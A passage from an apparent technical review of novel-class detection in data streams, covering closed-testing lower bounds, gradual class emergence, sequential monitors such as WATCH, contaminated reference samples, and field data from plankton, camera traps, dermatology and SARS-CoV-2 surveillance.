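SENCForest can keep several forests, each of which learns a limited number of new classes. It recognises a returning class as long as it still has the forest that learned it. To save memory, it deletes forests that have not been useful for a long time, or the least used one if it reaches its limit on the number of forests. Mu and colleagues tested this on a stream of handwritten digits with twelve emerging classes. There are only ten digits, so some returned after an absence. SENCForest kept at most three forests and maintained good accuracy without any labels after the start. ECSMiner received labels, but its accuracy declined as the stream went on.

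The cluster summaries are small, so a team could keep the summaries of deleted classes and compare each new cluster with them. A match would suggest that a species has returned, and a taxonomist could confirm this from a few specimens.

### A guaranteed minimum number of aliens

Magnani and colleagues' method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the number of aliens in a group of items, even when it cannot identify which items are aliens. It relies on *closed testing*, which tests every possible subgroup for aliens.

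Suppose a scientist has three specimens, each with a p-value of 0.12, and is willing to accept a 10% risk of error. No specimen is significant alone, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at γ = 0.10 flags none of them. But she can also combine the p-values of several specimens with Fisher's test. If the reference sample is very large, so that the p-values are practically independent, the results are:

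| Group | Combined p-value | Evidence of an alien at the 10% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one specimen | 0.12 | No |
| Any two specimens | 0.075 | Yes |
| All three specimens | 0.048 | Yes |

Closed testing rules out that a group is entirely nominal only if the test is significant for that group and for every larger group that contains it. Here the test is significant for all three pairs and for the full set, so at most one specimen can be nominal. At least two of the three are therefore aliens, but the scientist still can't tell which specimens they are.

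The lower bound for a group is its size minus the size of its largest subgroup that could still be purely nominal. The guarantee depends only on the test for the set of all truly nominal specimens. With a probability of at least 90%, this test correctly finds no evidence of an alien. When this happens, closed testing cannot rule out that set or any part of it, so no lower bound can exceed the true number of aliens. Because the bounds for all groups then hold at once, the scientist may look at the data before choosing a group.

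A thousand specimens have about 10^301 possible subgroups, far too many to test one by one. For several common tests, mathematical shortcuts quickly give the same result as testing every subgroup. One is the Simes test, which finds evidence of a novel class whenever the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag at least one specimen. With this test, the shortcut's computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of specimens.

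### Why it matters where the aliens are

Suppose a survey of 10,000 specimens includes 20 aliens, each with a p-value of 0.05. A test based on the average p-value would not detect them, because they lower the average by only 0.0009, while its standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.0029.

If all 20 aliens come from one net of 100 specimens and the scientist tests that net separately, the aliens lower its average p-value by 0.09. That is about three standard deviations, since the standard deviation of an average over 100 specimens is about 0.029. Closed testing would typically conclude that at least a dozen specimens in the net are aliens. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at γ = 0.10 would typically flag none, because it flags a p-value of 0.05 only if at least 50 of the 100 specimens have p-values that low.

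Here the burst helps because it concentrates the aliens in one net. But, as with small batches, false positives add up if the scientist tests 100 nets separately. She can avoid this by testing the whole survey together and then computing bounds for individual nets. These bounds are valid for all nets at once, but she may miss a small burst among 10,000 specimens.

Like the false-alarm guarantee, the lower bound remains valid if aliens arrive in bursts, but it requires the nominal specimens to be interchangeable with the reference sample. Pooling makes the test sensitive to even small differences between the two. If silt lowered the average p-value of 1,000 nominal specimens from 0.50 to 0.47, the average would fall by more than three standard deviations, and the test could falsely detect aliens.

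### Choosing a test, and the results

The Simes test works best when a few aliens have extreme scores, whereas Fisher's test and the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which uses the average p-value, work best when many aliens have slightly high scores. Magnani and colleagues also mention bounds based on higher criticism, but those require independent p-values, and p-values computed from a shared reference sample are not independent.

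The ACODE software chooses a classifier and test automatically. It first mixes the reference sample and the items under test into one pool, then tries each combination of classifier and test on that pool, with separate tuning data as the reference. It picks the combination that gives the highest lower bound, separates the pool again, and recalculates the bound with the original reference sample. The bound stays valid because the choice did not depend on which pooled items were reference items. A user who ran every combination on the final comparison and reported the best result would falsely report aliens too often.

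Some of ACODE's classifiers can also use similarity between aliens. They learn to separate nominal training data from a pool of reference and test items. If many aliens look alike, one region contains more pooled items than expected from the training data, so items there can get high scores. The guarantee still holds because the classifier is trained without information about which pooled items come from the reference sample.

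Magnani and colleagues ran an experiment with six classifiers and five tests on generated data with 1,000 variables, testing 1,000 items at a time and repeating each setting 100 times. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test gave the highest lower bounds. ACODE came close to the best combination of classifier and test, although it was not given that combination in advance. Classifiers that learned only from nominal data generally did better here than those that also used the pool. For selections of only the highest-scoring items, the Simes test was best when the selection was very small, and the other two tests were better when it was moderately large.

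In another experiment, an adversary deliberately hid the aliens. It trained a detector on 1,000 nominal items, generated more nominal items in groups of three, and kept the one in each group closest to the detector's decision boundary. Each alien looked ordinary on its own, but as a group their scores varied less than those of nominal items. The five standard tests missed them, but a sixth, which estimates the shape of the aliens' score distribution from the data, detected them.

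Magnani and colleagues also analysed simulated particle collisions from a 2020 physics competition. Each test set had 10,000 collisions, of which 0% to 15% were signals of interest, and the reference sample had 1,000. With these sample sizes and γ = 0.10, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags either no collisions or at least 100. ACODE's lower bounds were more informative than the number of collisions Benjamini-Hochberg flagged, especially with Fisher's test or the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test.

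## What happens when a novel class emerges gradually?

A class that emerges gradually gives a detector only a few aliens at first, unlike a burst, which gives it many similar ones in a short time. The first few may look much like a known class. In a prevalence ramp, only the new class's share of the data changes, as when a southern mayfly slowly spreads into a region. In content drift, the class's appearance changes, as when a new computer virus starts as a small modification of a known one and then diverges.

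### What each form does to the recall guarantee

If the prevalence of aliens, α, rises while the mixture sample is being collected, the sample violates the proof's assumption that all its items come from one distribution. The subtraction still works with the average α in place of a fixed one, because the stream as a whole is still a mixture of nominal items and aliens. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error at a threshold chosen in advance, doesn't require identical distributions either.

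The bound on α is harder to preserve. Suppose a team inspected part of last year's stream and found an α of 0.1%, but α averages 0.4% while this year's mixture sample accumulates. The algorithm then targets 95% of only a quarter of the aliens, so with a good detector it catches about 24% of them. Using the latest share instead can overestimate α. If the share rises steadily from zero, its value at the end of the sample is twice the average, which is enough to make even a perfect detector flag about 90% of nominal specimens.

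Content drift breaks the assumption of a fixed alien distribution, and the effect depends on which stage the team calibrated on. Suppose nominal scores are standard normal, and alien scores have the same distribution shifted up by 1 at an early stage and by 3 later.

| Aliens used for calibration | Nominal items flagged | Early aliens caught | Later aliens caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 74% | 95% | over 99.9% |
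| Later | 9% | 36% | 95% |

A threshold calibrated on early members of a new species, when they still resemble known species, will catch most of the new species but raise many false alarms. A threshold calibrated on species that are already distinct will miss most members of the next species that begins to diverge.

Content drift can also look exactly like a ramp. Suppose a new species makes up 2% of the stream throughout, but at first nine in ten of its members look just like a known species. Only 0.2% of the unlabelled stream then looks unfamiliar, the same as if a fully distinct species made up 0.2% of the stream. As more members of the new species come to look distinct, the unfamiliar share rises to 2%, although the species has become no more common.

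Blanchard and colleagues' definition of α hides this because it counts only the smallest share of aliens that explains the data. That share is 0.2% here, so a method could catch 95% of the strange specimens and still miss about 90% of the species. Vejling and colleagues make a related assumption in their contamination tests, that the novel distribution contains no part of the nominal one. They interpret this as limiting the test to data that nobody could confuse with the buyer's own.

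### A new class or a changed old one?

Even a large change in the data does not show that a new class has arrived. Suppose a survey collects 1,000 larvae of a known species in its first year, all pale. In the second year it collects 800 pale larvae and 200 dark ones. The dark larvae may belong to a new species, or to the known species but have grown up in darker water. The images are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only images must raise the same alarms.

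| What the method does | If the dark larvae are a new species | If they belong to the known species |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all dark larvae | Recall is 100% and no alarm is false | Every alarm is false |
| Flags nothing | Recall is 0% | No alarm is false |

A method that catches 95% of the dark larvae when they are a new class must also flag 95% of them when they are not, or 19% of all nominal specimens that year. A million more images would not help, because both explanations would fit them equally well.

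This does not contradict the false-alarm guarantee, because a known species that has darkened is no longer exchangeable with the reference sample. A known species that darkens and a new species that diverges are hardest to tell apart when the change is gradual, because both can produce an unbroken series from pale to dark.

The same limit applies to monitoring deployed classifiers in general. In a review of earlier work, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, note that when true labels arrive late, input monitors may fail to distinguish a harmless shift from a change in how inputs relate to labels. The correct labels can also change while the input statistics stay the same. This happens at the start of content drift if the first members of a new species look just like an old one.

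### How long does an ideal test take to notice a ramp?

The question has a clearer answer for a ramp, if the nominal classes stay the same. Suppose α rises by g with every item, so that it equals gt after t items. A fixed threshold flags a share R of aliens and a share f of nominal items. A sequential test then keeps a running likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the flags so far are with the ramp than without it, and sounds an alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000. The expected delay follows from a rough calculation:

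1. When the alien share is α, each item adds about α²χ²/2 to the logarithm of the ratio on average. Here χ² = (R − f)²/(f(1 − f)), which measures how far apart the two flag rates are.
2. Since α = gt, the first T items together add about g²T³χ²/6.
3. Setting this equal to L, the logarithm of the alarm threshold, gives T ≈ (6L/(g²χ²))^(1/3).
4. About gT²/2 aliens have arrived by then.

With R = 95% and f = 5%, χ² is about 17, and L = ln 1,000 is about 6.9. The table's last column assumes 18,279 specimens a year, the size of the Finnish test set.

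| Rise in α per item (g) | Items before the alarm | Aliens before the alarm | α at the alarm | Time at the Finnish rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2,900 | 42 | 2.9% | 2 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13,000 | 90 | 1.3% | 9 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 62,000 | 195 | 0.6% | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 290,000 | 420 | 0.3% | 16 years |

The slower the class emerges, the more aliens arrive before the alarm. With a ramp ten times slower, detection takes about 4.6 times as many items, and about 2.2 times as many aliens arrive before the alarm, even though they make up a smaller share of the stream. Slower growth also means more aliens when the class doubles at regular intervals, as an epidemic can (see "How do novel classes arrive in ecological and medical records?"). If the doubling time is a hundred times longer, about ten times as many arrive before the alarm.

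The test takes longer to detect a gradual ramp than a sudden arrival. If the class had jumped straight to the share it had reached when the alarm went off, the test would have needed a third as many items and let in two thirds as many aliens.

Requiring stronger evidence adds little delay, because the delay grows with the cube root of L. Raising the alarm threshold from a thousand to a million lengthens it by only 26%. A better detector makes more difference. If f is 0.5% instead of 5%, the slowest ramp in the table takes about 130,000 items to detect, and about 90 aliens arrive before the alarm instead of 420.

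The fixed threshold flags most of these aliens individually, about 400 of the 420 in the slowest ramp. But it also flags about 14,500 nominal specimens over the same period, and nothing distinguishes the 400 aliens from them. A scientist who examined every flagged specimen could expect to find the new species after about 14,000 items, including 700 false alarms, long before the statistical test detected anything.

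The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that f, R, g and the start of the ramp are known. The value of f matters most. Over the slowest ramp, the aliens raise the average flag rate from 5% to about 5.13%. A team needs about 250,000 reference specimens to measure f accurately enough for that rise to be three standard deviations. If anything else raises the flag rate by 0.13 percentage points, such as an ageing camera lamp, the test will falsely signal a new class.

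### Experiments with withheld digits

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, compared sudden and gradual arrivals directly. They trained a simple classifier on images of nine of the ten handwritten digits and later introduced the tenth. Their monitor saw only the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. Each test stream had 2,000 items in batches of 20, and the withheld digit could appear only in the second half. They ran 50 streams for each of eight withheld digits in each of these scenarios:

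- **Sudden.** The new digit immediately makes up 25%, 50% or 100% of items and stays at that level.
- **Temporary.** The new digit makes up 50% or 100% of items for 15 batches and then disappears.
- **Gradual.** The share rises by 5 percentage points per batch, up to 50% or 100%, or by 5 points every three batches until the stream ends.

The monitor has to check for a change repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. In a simulation, Ackerman and colleagues tested the mean of a growing sample 81 times at the 5% level, and about 23% of runs had at least one false alarm. With 81 independent samples, the probability of at least one would be over 98%. They therefore used a *change point model*. After each item, it splits the stream at every possible earlier point, compares the confidences before and after each split, and raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold that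 increases over time.

The target false alarm rate was 5%. The version that tested for any change in the distribution had a rate near 5%, and the version that tested only for a change in the mean had a rate of about 10%. Two simpler methods that repeated an ordinary test without correction gave far more false alarms.

Gradual arrivals took the longest to detect. Detection also tended to be slow for the sudden 25% arrival, and it was fastest for arrivals at 100%. Missed alarms were rare in most scenarios and most common for the sudden 25% arrival and the 50% arrival that disappeared after 15 batches.

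So a slow start delayed detection but seldom prevented it, though these ramps were steep for a survey. The slowest reached 85% within 1,000 items, about 800 times as steep as the 10⁻⁶ ramp in the table above. In all three, the new digit ended up making up at least half of the stream, so the monitor had many later chances to detect it. The results don't show how well it would detect a class that levels off at 1%.

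Ackerman and colleagues also scored each method with a loss function that penalises delay less when fewer novel items are present. The slowest ramp still scored worse than the faster ramp to 100%, but the gap was smaller than the difference in delay. This loss function makes sense if harm depends on the current share of novel items. If every novel item does the same harm, the total number of novel items matters, and by the ideal calculation that total is higher for slower ramps.

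In the same study, the classifier was sometimes more confident about the unfamiliar digit than about familiar ones, so a monitor that checks only for falling confidence can miss a new class. When the monitor also picked out up to ten of the most unusual items after a detected change, the withheld digit often made up 60% or more of them on average. That is enough for a person to see what has changed, although the share was highest when the new digit arrived most abruptly.

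### Test martingales and WATCH

A *test martingale* is another way to check a stream continuously without accumulating false alarms. It works like a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on each new conformal p-value before seeing it. If the items are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so no strategy makes money on average. One bet multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − p, which gives 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for a p-value of 0.9. Jean Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits the probability that her wealth ever reaches c euros to 1/c. If she raises an alarm at 1,000 euros, the risk of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long she plays.

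*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system built on this principle and designed to ignore harmless changes. One martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system trains a model to tell old inputs from new ones and uses that model to reweight the reference sample to resemble the new inputs. A second martingale tests whether the new data are consistent with the reweighted sample, and the system raises an alarm if they aren't.

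One experiment mixed brightened photographs into a stream of normal ones. An ordinary test martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level of corruption. WATCH adapted to that level, reacted to a stronger one without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm only at the strongest. On three tabular data sets with harmful changes, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 items. An earlier sequential test with similar protection against false alarms took 537, 603 and 803.

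The change points in these experiments were abrupt, so the delays don't apply to a class that emerges gradually. If the bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 − p and every alien gets a p-value near zero, each alien increases the gambler's wealth by half, while each nominal item reduces it by about 4.5% on average (on a logarithmic scale). Her wealth then grows in the long run only if more than about 10% of the items are aliens. A bet one tenth as large breaks even at just under 1% aliens, but each alien adds only 5% to her wealth. WATCH divides its wealth among several strategies that switch between bets, so its break-even point is different, but any such system involves a choice between large bets for sudden changes and small bets for slow ones.

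The start of the ramp is also unknown, and a gambler may have lost most of her money before it begins. WATCH limits this loss by keeping a fifth of its starting wealth in reserve. Prinster and colleagues also tested a *Shiryaev-Roberts* version, which in effect starts a new gambler at every item and adds up their winnings. It reduced the delays on the same three data sets to 102, 156 and 143 items. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms occur on average.

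Using WATCH to find new classes raises two further problems. Its main martingale scores each prediction against the true label, but an insect survey has true labels only for specimens that a taxonomist has examined. WATCH also adapts to mild shifts in the inputs, so if a new species first appears among specimens that resemble known ones, the system may treat it as such a shift and adjust to it instead of flagging it.

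Earlier versions of the central theorem also omitted a necessary condition: a new item may depend on which items came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added the condition and a counterexample of three observations, and say that their experiments are unaffected. In practice, WATCH also stops extending its reference sample once it starts to adapt. Successive p-values then share the same sample, so the guarantee holds only if that sample is large enough to match the true distribution of scores.

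### How a rolling reference sample absorbs a new class

Conditions change in most surveys, and replacing the oldest specimens in the reference sample with the newest helps keep it up to date. However, any aliens among the new specimens become part of the standard for what is nominal.

Suppose the reference sample is always the latest 10,000 specimens, and the system flags a new specimen if it scores within the top 1% of that sample. Suppose also that the detector is perfect, so every alien scores higher than every nominal specimen. A new species appears and its share of the stream rises by 10⁻⁶ per item, so its share of the reference sample lags half a percentage point behind.

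| Aliens in the stream | Aliens in the reference sample | Aliens flagged | Share of all specimens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 67% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 22% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 11% | 1.1% |

Once aliens fill the top 1% of the reference sample, a new alien has to outscore most other aliens to be flagged. By the time aliens make up a tenth of the stream, the system treats 89% of them as nominal. The overall alarm rate rises only from 1% to 1.5% before falling back towards 1%, so it gives little warning. If aliens spread a hundred times more slowly, the rate never exceeds 1.005%.

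A buffer-based method avoids this problem, but it can detect a novel class only after enough similar aliens arrive close together (see "When does clustering make novel classes easier to detect?").

Keeping flagged specimens out of the reference sample is an obvious remedy, but it raises the false-alarm rate over time. The system also flags 1% of nominal specimens, and removing them cuts off the top of the nominal distribution, so the new top 1% begins at a lower score. The system flags about 2% of nominal specimens after the sample has been completely replaced once, and about 10.5% after ten replacements. To prevent this, the team has to identify the false alarms and return them to the sample.

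### What a contaminated reference sample does

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out how much damage such contamination causes. Suppose the reference sample contains n_0 nominal items and n_1 aliens, and the system flags items with a p-value of u or less. Let E be the expected share of the reference aliens that score at or below the resulting threshold. They prove that the probability of flagging a nominal item is at most

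u − n_1/(n_0 + 1) × (1 − u − E).

If the reference aliens tend to have high scores, E is smaller than 1 − u, and the false positive rate is below u. In a sample with 950 nominal specimens and 50 aliens that outscore all of them, a cut-off of 1% bounds the false positive rate at about 0.1%. If the aliens instead have unusually low scores, E can be as high as 1 and the bound rises to about 1.05%, so this level of contamination can hardly increase the false positive rate.

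Recall suffers far more. With the same 50 high-scoring aliens in the sample, a new member of their species gets a p-value of 1% or less only if at most nine of the 50 score as high or higher, which has a probability of 10 in 51, or about 20%. With a clean sample, the system would flag every one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does even worse. To flag ten aliens among 1,000 specimens at γ = 0.10, it needs ten p-values of 0.001 or less, but a typical alien now has a p-value of about 0.026.

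In experiments on nine data sets, Bashari and colleagues also found that contamination made the tests too cautious. They compared two ways to clean the reference sample. *Naive-Trim* removes the highest scores without checking them. Like excluding every flagged specimen, this cuts off the nominal tail, and on the Shuttle data, with 5% contamination, it pushed the false positive rate well above the target. *Label-Trim* has an expert examine the highest-scoring items, for example 50 of them, and removes only the confirmed aliens. Label-Trim made the tests more sensitive, especially when the target false positive rate was low and the sample contained few aliens.

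In the example with 50 high-scoring aliens, a taxonomist who examined the top 50 specimens would remove all the aliens and restore full recall. Label-Trim suits a prevalence ramp, where the aliens look different from the start. Under content drift, the first aliens to enter the sample have ordinary scores, so an expert who checks only the highest-scoring specimens is unlikely to see them.

### Fixed or updated?

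A fixed reference sample cannot include a new class that appears after the sample was collected, but it becomes outdated as the normal data change. In *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams*, Mendelson and Lerner trained several detectors on two clusters of normal data and then moved one of the clusters. The accuracy of three common static methods, including the Isolation Forest, fell as the cluster moved further. Mendelson and Lerner's own algorithm stayed accurate because it updates its clusters as new data arrive.

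That algorithm compares each new item with the known clusters, taking their shape into account. It labels the item novel if it fits none of them, and otherwise adds it to the nearest cluster. Once a cluster has grown by 10%, the algorithm recalculates its centre and spread. Mendelson and Lerner describe a trade-off in the timing of these updates. If the algorithm updates after every item, its mistakes affect the next decision, but if it waits for a large batch, its model of the normal data becomes outdated. On a set of simulated financial transactions, the timing made little difference, with the AUC staying between 0.90 and 0.92 for update points from 1% to 99% growth.

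These experiments test whether an algorithm can follow a normal class that moves. The anomalies in the moving-cluster test were scattered at random and made up 1% of the data, so they could not shift a cluster towards them as a slowly diverging class could. The network intrusion data come closer to a slowly diverging class, because some attacks by remote users overlapped the clusters of normal traffic. The algorithm missed many of these attacks and, under its own rule, used those it had accepted as normal to update its model of normal traffic.

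A team could test each new batch before adding it to the reference sample, for instance with the contamination tests of Vejling and colleagues. If each batch replaces the whole sample and is tested only against its predecessor, with up to 1% novel specimens allowed, nearly 10% of the sample could be novel compared with the original after ten replacements. Comparing every batch with the original sample keeps the limit at 1%, but the test will then reject batches in which familiar species have changed.

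Keeping both samples and comparing their results takes little extra effort. In the rolling example above, once the new species makes up 10% of the stream, the system flags 10.9% of specimens with a fixed sample but only 1.1% with the rolling sample. A gap that large shows that something has changed slowly. A taxonomist can then examine some of the specimens flagged only with the fixed sample to see whether they belong to a new species or to an old one that looks different.

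## How do novel classes arrive in ecological and medical records?

Field records can show how often aliens are rare, clustered or slow to emerge. Three measurements cover most of what the guarantees depend on. The first is the alien fraction in each period, such as a week or a season, which determines how much data the recall guarantee needs. The second is clustering, measured as the variance of the alien counts per period divided by their mean. This ratio is about 1 if aliens arrive independently at a steady rate, and about 20 if they arrive in independent bursts of 20. If a record has no counts per period, the number of items one event produces is a rough substitute. The third is the onset, the time from the first case until the class makes up 1% and then 10% of items.

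None of the records below supplies all three. They also include only the aliens that somebody recognised, so it matters how people found and labelled them.

### Insects and plankton

Taxonomists identified every specimen in the Finnish insect survey, so its alien fraction of 0.4% does not depend on a detector. But this is a single figure for one year, so it can't be used to estimate the fraction's variance or when the unfamiliar species began to appear. Some of these species may also be new only to the data, since the sampled lakes changed between the two years. The survey violates the assumption that the mixture sample contains enough aliens.

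In plankton samples, a much larger share of images falls outside the trained classes. The Imaging FlowCytobot, an automatic underwater microscope, draws 5 ml of water about every 20 minutes and photographs the particles in it. For *Towards operational phytoplankton recognition with automated high-throughput imaging* (2022), Kraft, Velhonoja and colleagues chose 59 samples that one of these instruments took in the Baltic Sea in 2021. They checked every image by hand, assigning it to one of 50 trained classes or leaving it unclassified. The dataset's page, *SYKE-plankton_IFCB_Utö_2021* (2022), lists about 57,000 images in the 50 classes and about 94,000 unclassifiable ones, 62% of the total.

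That 62% includes species outside the 50 classes, detritus, and probably known species in images too poor to identify. Unlisted species and detritus both count as aliens, so aliens may be common here. With an alien fraction of 50%, Liu and colleagues' theorem requires only about 7,900 images per sample. But the theorem covers recall counted over individual items, so the detector could still miss every image of a rare new species.

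The 62% is a total for the year and doesn't show how the share varied between samples. Anyone could calculate that variation from the public images, but the samples were not chosen at random. Kraft and colleagues started with one per week, then added more from seasons in which they expected to find scarce classes.

A change in the mix of known classes can also raise the false positive rate. Kraft and colleagues' classifier rejects an image if its probability is below a threshold for its class. It rejected 6% of the cyanobacteria and 65% of the green algae. If the known-class images in a stream went from all cyanobacteria to half cyanobacteria and half green algae, the false positive rate would rise from 6% to about 36% without any new species. Plankton communities change quickly. In July 2021, one type of cyanobacteria peaked on the 2nd and dropped within days, while another peaked on the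 5th. Test images from such a period are not exchangeable with a reference sample from another season, so the false-alarm guarantee fails.

*WHOI-Plankton* (2015) describes a similar instrument on the American coast, where an expert labels two randomly chosen hours of data about every two weeks. These hours are representative but few. If a species is in the water for only one day of a fortnight, there is an 86% chance that neither hour falls on that day. Of the 3.4 million labelled images, two million belong to a class called "mix", which holds small, undifferentiated particles. The classifier has a class for these particles, so they are not aliens, but a small unfamiliar species could be labelled "mix" without anyone noticing.

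People can also miss a member of a novel class because the classifier gives it a wrong label with high confidence. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) notes that field instruments capture both species absent from the training data and particles that are not plankton, and that closely related species differ only subtly. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on ten categories from a Baltic Sea data set and tested it on images from other categories. Its average confidence in its wrong labels was 0.71, and its confidence was above 0.90 for 28% of the unknown images. A team that examined only images with a confidence below 0.90 would miss that 28% and undercount members of novel classes.

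Particular unknown categories were also repeatedly mistaken for particular known ones, so a new species could look like a bloom of a familiar one. A threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images still badly distorted the estimated composition of the plankton on all three data sets that Chen and colleagues tested, mainly because it rejected so many known specimens. They built their test communities by drawing 500 images at random, often with the unknown share fixed at 0%, 10%, 20% or 40%. Their results therefore show how errors affect the counts, but not how common or clustered unknown categories are in the sea.

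### Camera traps

A camera trap takes photographs when an animal triggers it, and the number it takes depends partly on the camera's settings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes cameras in the American Southwest that take one to five images per trigger, at about one per second. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) reports that cameras in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique took two photographs per trigger, with 30 seconds between triggers. An animal that stayed in view of one of these cameras for five minutes could therefore appear in about 20 photographs.

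Images from the same burst are far from independent. If the within-burst correlation is 0.9, the design-effect formula gives five frames an effective sample size of about 1.1. Animals from known classes also trigger bursts, so the nominal images are clustered too, and the false-alarm guarantee fails unless the team keeps one frame per visit.

The alien fraction is harder to find because the best-known benchmarks exclude aliens on purpose. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) covers 276 species at 552 locations in 12 countries, and *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) covers 206 species at 414 locations. Both draw their training and test images from different locations, which would be a natural way to measure how often a classifier meets a species it has never seen. But the organisers of both competitions removed every test image whose class did not occur in the training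 set, so the alien fraction in the released data is zero.

An earlier edition, *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019), contains 292,732 images from 143 locations, unfiltered, as biologists normally receive them. The locations are all in one region, so that the species stay the same from place to place. Its creators left never-before-seen species for later work and estimate that up to 5% of the labels are wrong. If the alien fraction were 0.4%, as in the Finnish survey, there could be 12 labelling errors for every alien.

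Long-running surveys would be a better source for when a new class first appears. *Bag of Tricks for Long-Tail Visual Recognition of Animal Species* (2022) describes Snapshot Serengeti, which has more than seven million images from 225 locations over 11 seasons. A few species make up most of the images, and many species have very few. The images and their dates could show when each species first appeared at a location, which totals per species can't.

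StreamTrap, a benchmark in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to a record over time. It follows 546 cameras for at least six months each and divides their images into 30-day intervals. On average, the two most common species at a camera account for about 71% of its images. Those two have about 4,500 images between them, and the two rarest have about 49, which would be roughly 0.8% of a typical camera's total. Ecologists already know these rare species, so the figure only suggests how rare a new one might be.

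Jeon and colleagues also measure how much the mix of species changes from one interval to the next, by summing the absolute changes in each species' share. One camera scored 0.77, meaning about 39% of the images in a typical interval would have to switch species to match the next one. Another scored 0.12, or about 6%. Some of this change is seasonal, and they note that an interval can resemble a much earlier one more than the one just before it. For both guarantees, nominal images from one month are therefore a poor reference for the next.

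StreamTrap does not report an alien fraction, because its main experiments assume that the list of species at each camera is known in advance. Its filters could also hide unusual animals. Jeon and colleagues kept only images in which an automatic detector found an animal with confidence above 0.8, and they set aside species with fewer than ten images in an interval for separate analysis. An unfamiliar animal that the detector missed would not appear in the data.

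### Skin conditions

In dermatology, novel classes can be common as a group even though each is rare. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as known and the other 199 as outliers. The outlier conditions make up 3,130 cases, about 22% of the total, and average 16 cases each, though some have only one.

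The researchers divided the outlier conditions into three groups, so that the detector trained on some rare conditions and faced entirely different ones in the test:

| | Known conditions | Known cases | Outlier conditions | Outlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The new method gives each rare training condition its own class and also learns to separate rare conditions from common ones. Its best version had the highest AUC among the single models compared using the same pretrained network, at 0.79, while a standard method that relies on the classifier's confidence reached 0.72. When set to catch 95% of the unseen conditions, the new method still flagged 66% of the known cases, compared with 81% for the standard one.

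If outliers made up 22% of cases, as in the full data set, a clinic using the new method at that setting would send about 72% of all patients for review, and about 29% of those flagged would have an unseen condition. In the test set, 53% of flagged cases would have an unseen condition, because outliers make up 44% of that set. Their share is twice as high there because the researchers divided the outliers evenly among the three groups but put most of the known cases into training.

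The 22% is closer to clinical experience than the 44%, but it comes from one tele-dermatology service with 17 sites in two states. Guha Roy and colleagues also removed cases with several conditions or several primary diagnoses, so a clinic that saw more complicated patients could have a different share. The published totals have no dates, so they don't show clustering or onset.

Several dermatologists diagnosed each case, so the labels did not depend on the detector. But every "novel" condition was therefore one that dermatologists could name. A disease unknown to medicine would have received an existing diagnosis or none. The assumption most at risk is that the alien distribution stays fixed, because with 199 conditions, the next patients with rare conditions may have different ones from those in the calibration data. The test is harder than clinical practice in one respect, because a real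 clinic would also see rare conditions from the training set again.

### Virus variants

Genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, comes closest to a dated record of how a new class becomes more common. Laboratories sequence the virus from a sample of positive tests and assign each sequence to a lineage. Each new lineage counts as a novel class.

*Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that emerged slowly. The first known sample was collected in South Africa on 22 November 2024. Detections stayed infrequent until September 2025, then rose to about 30% of sequences in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands between November and January. BA.3.2 has 70 to 75 changes in its spike protein compared with the strains on which the 2025–26 vaccines are based, so its sequence was distinctive from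 the start.

Other lineages spread much faster. *Tracking the prevalence and emergence of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern* reports on BA.2 in one region. *The rising SARS‐CoV‐2 JN.1 variant* gives the early American figure for JN.1, and *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants* gives the later one. The most recent case is PJ.2.1, in Public Health Ontario's *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario* (2026).

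| Variant and place | Earlier point | Later point |
|---|---|---|
| BA.2, one region | First detection in February 2022 | Complete replacement of BA.1 by the end of April 2022 |
| JN.1, United States | Under 0.1% at the end of October 2023 | Predominant from 6 January 2024 |
| BA.3.2, Netherlands | First detection on 12 April 2025 | About 30% between November 2025 and January 2026 |
| BA.3.2, United States | First detection on 27 June 2025 | 0.55% for 1 December 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
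| PJ.2.1, Ontario | 3.1% for 26 July to 22 August 2026 | 13.0% for 23 August to 19 September 2026 |

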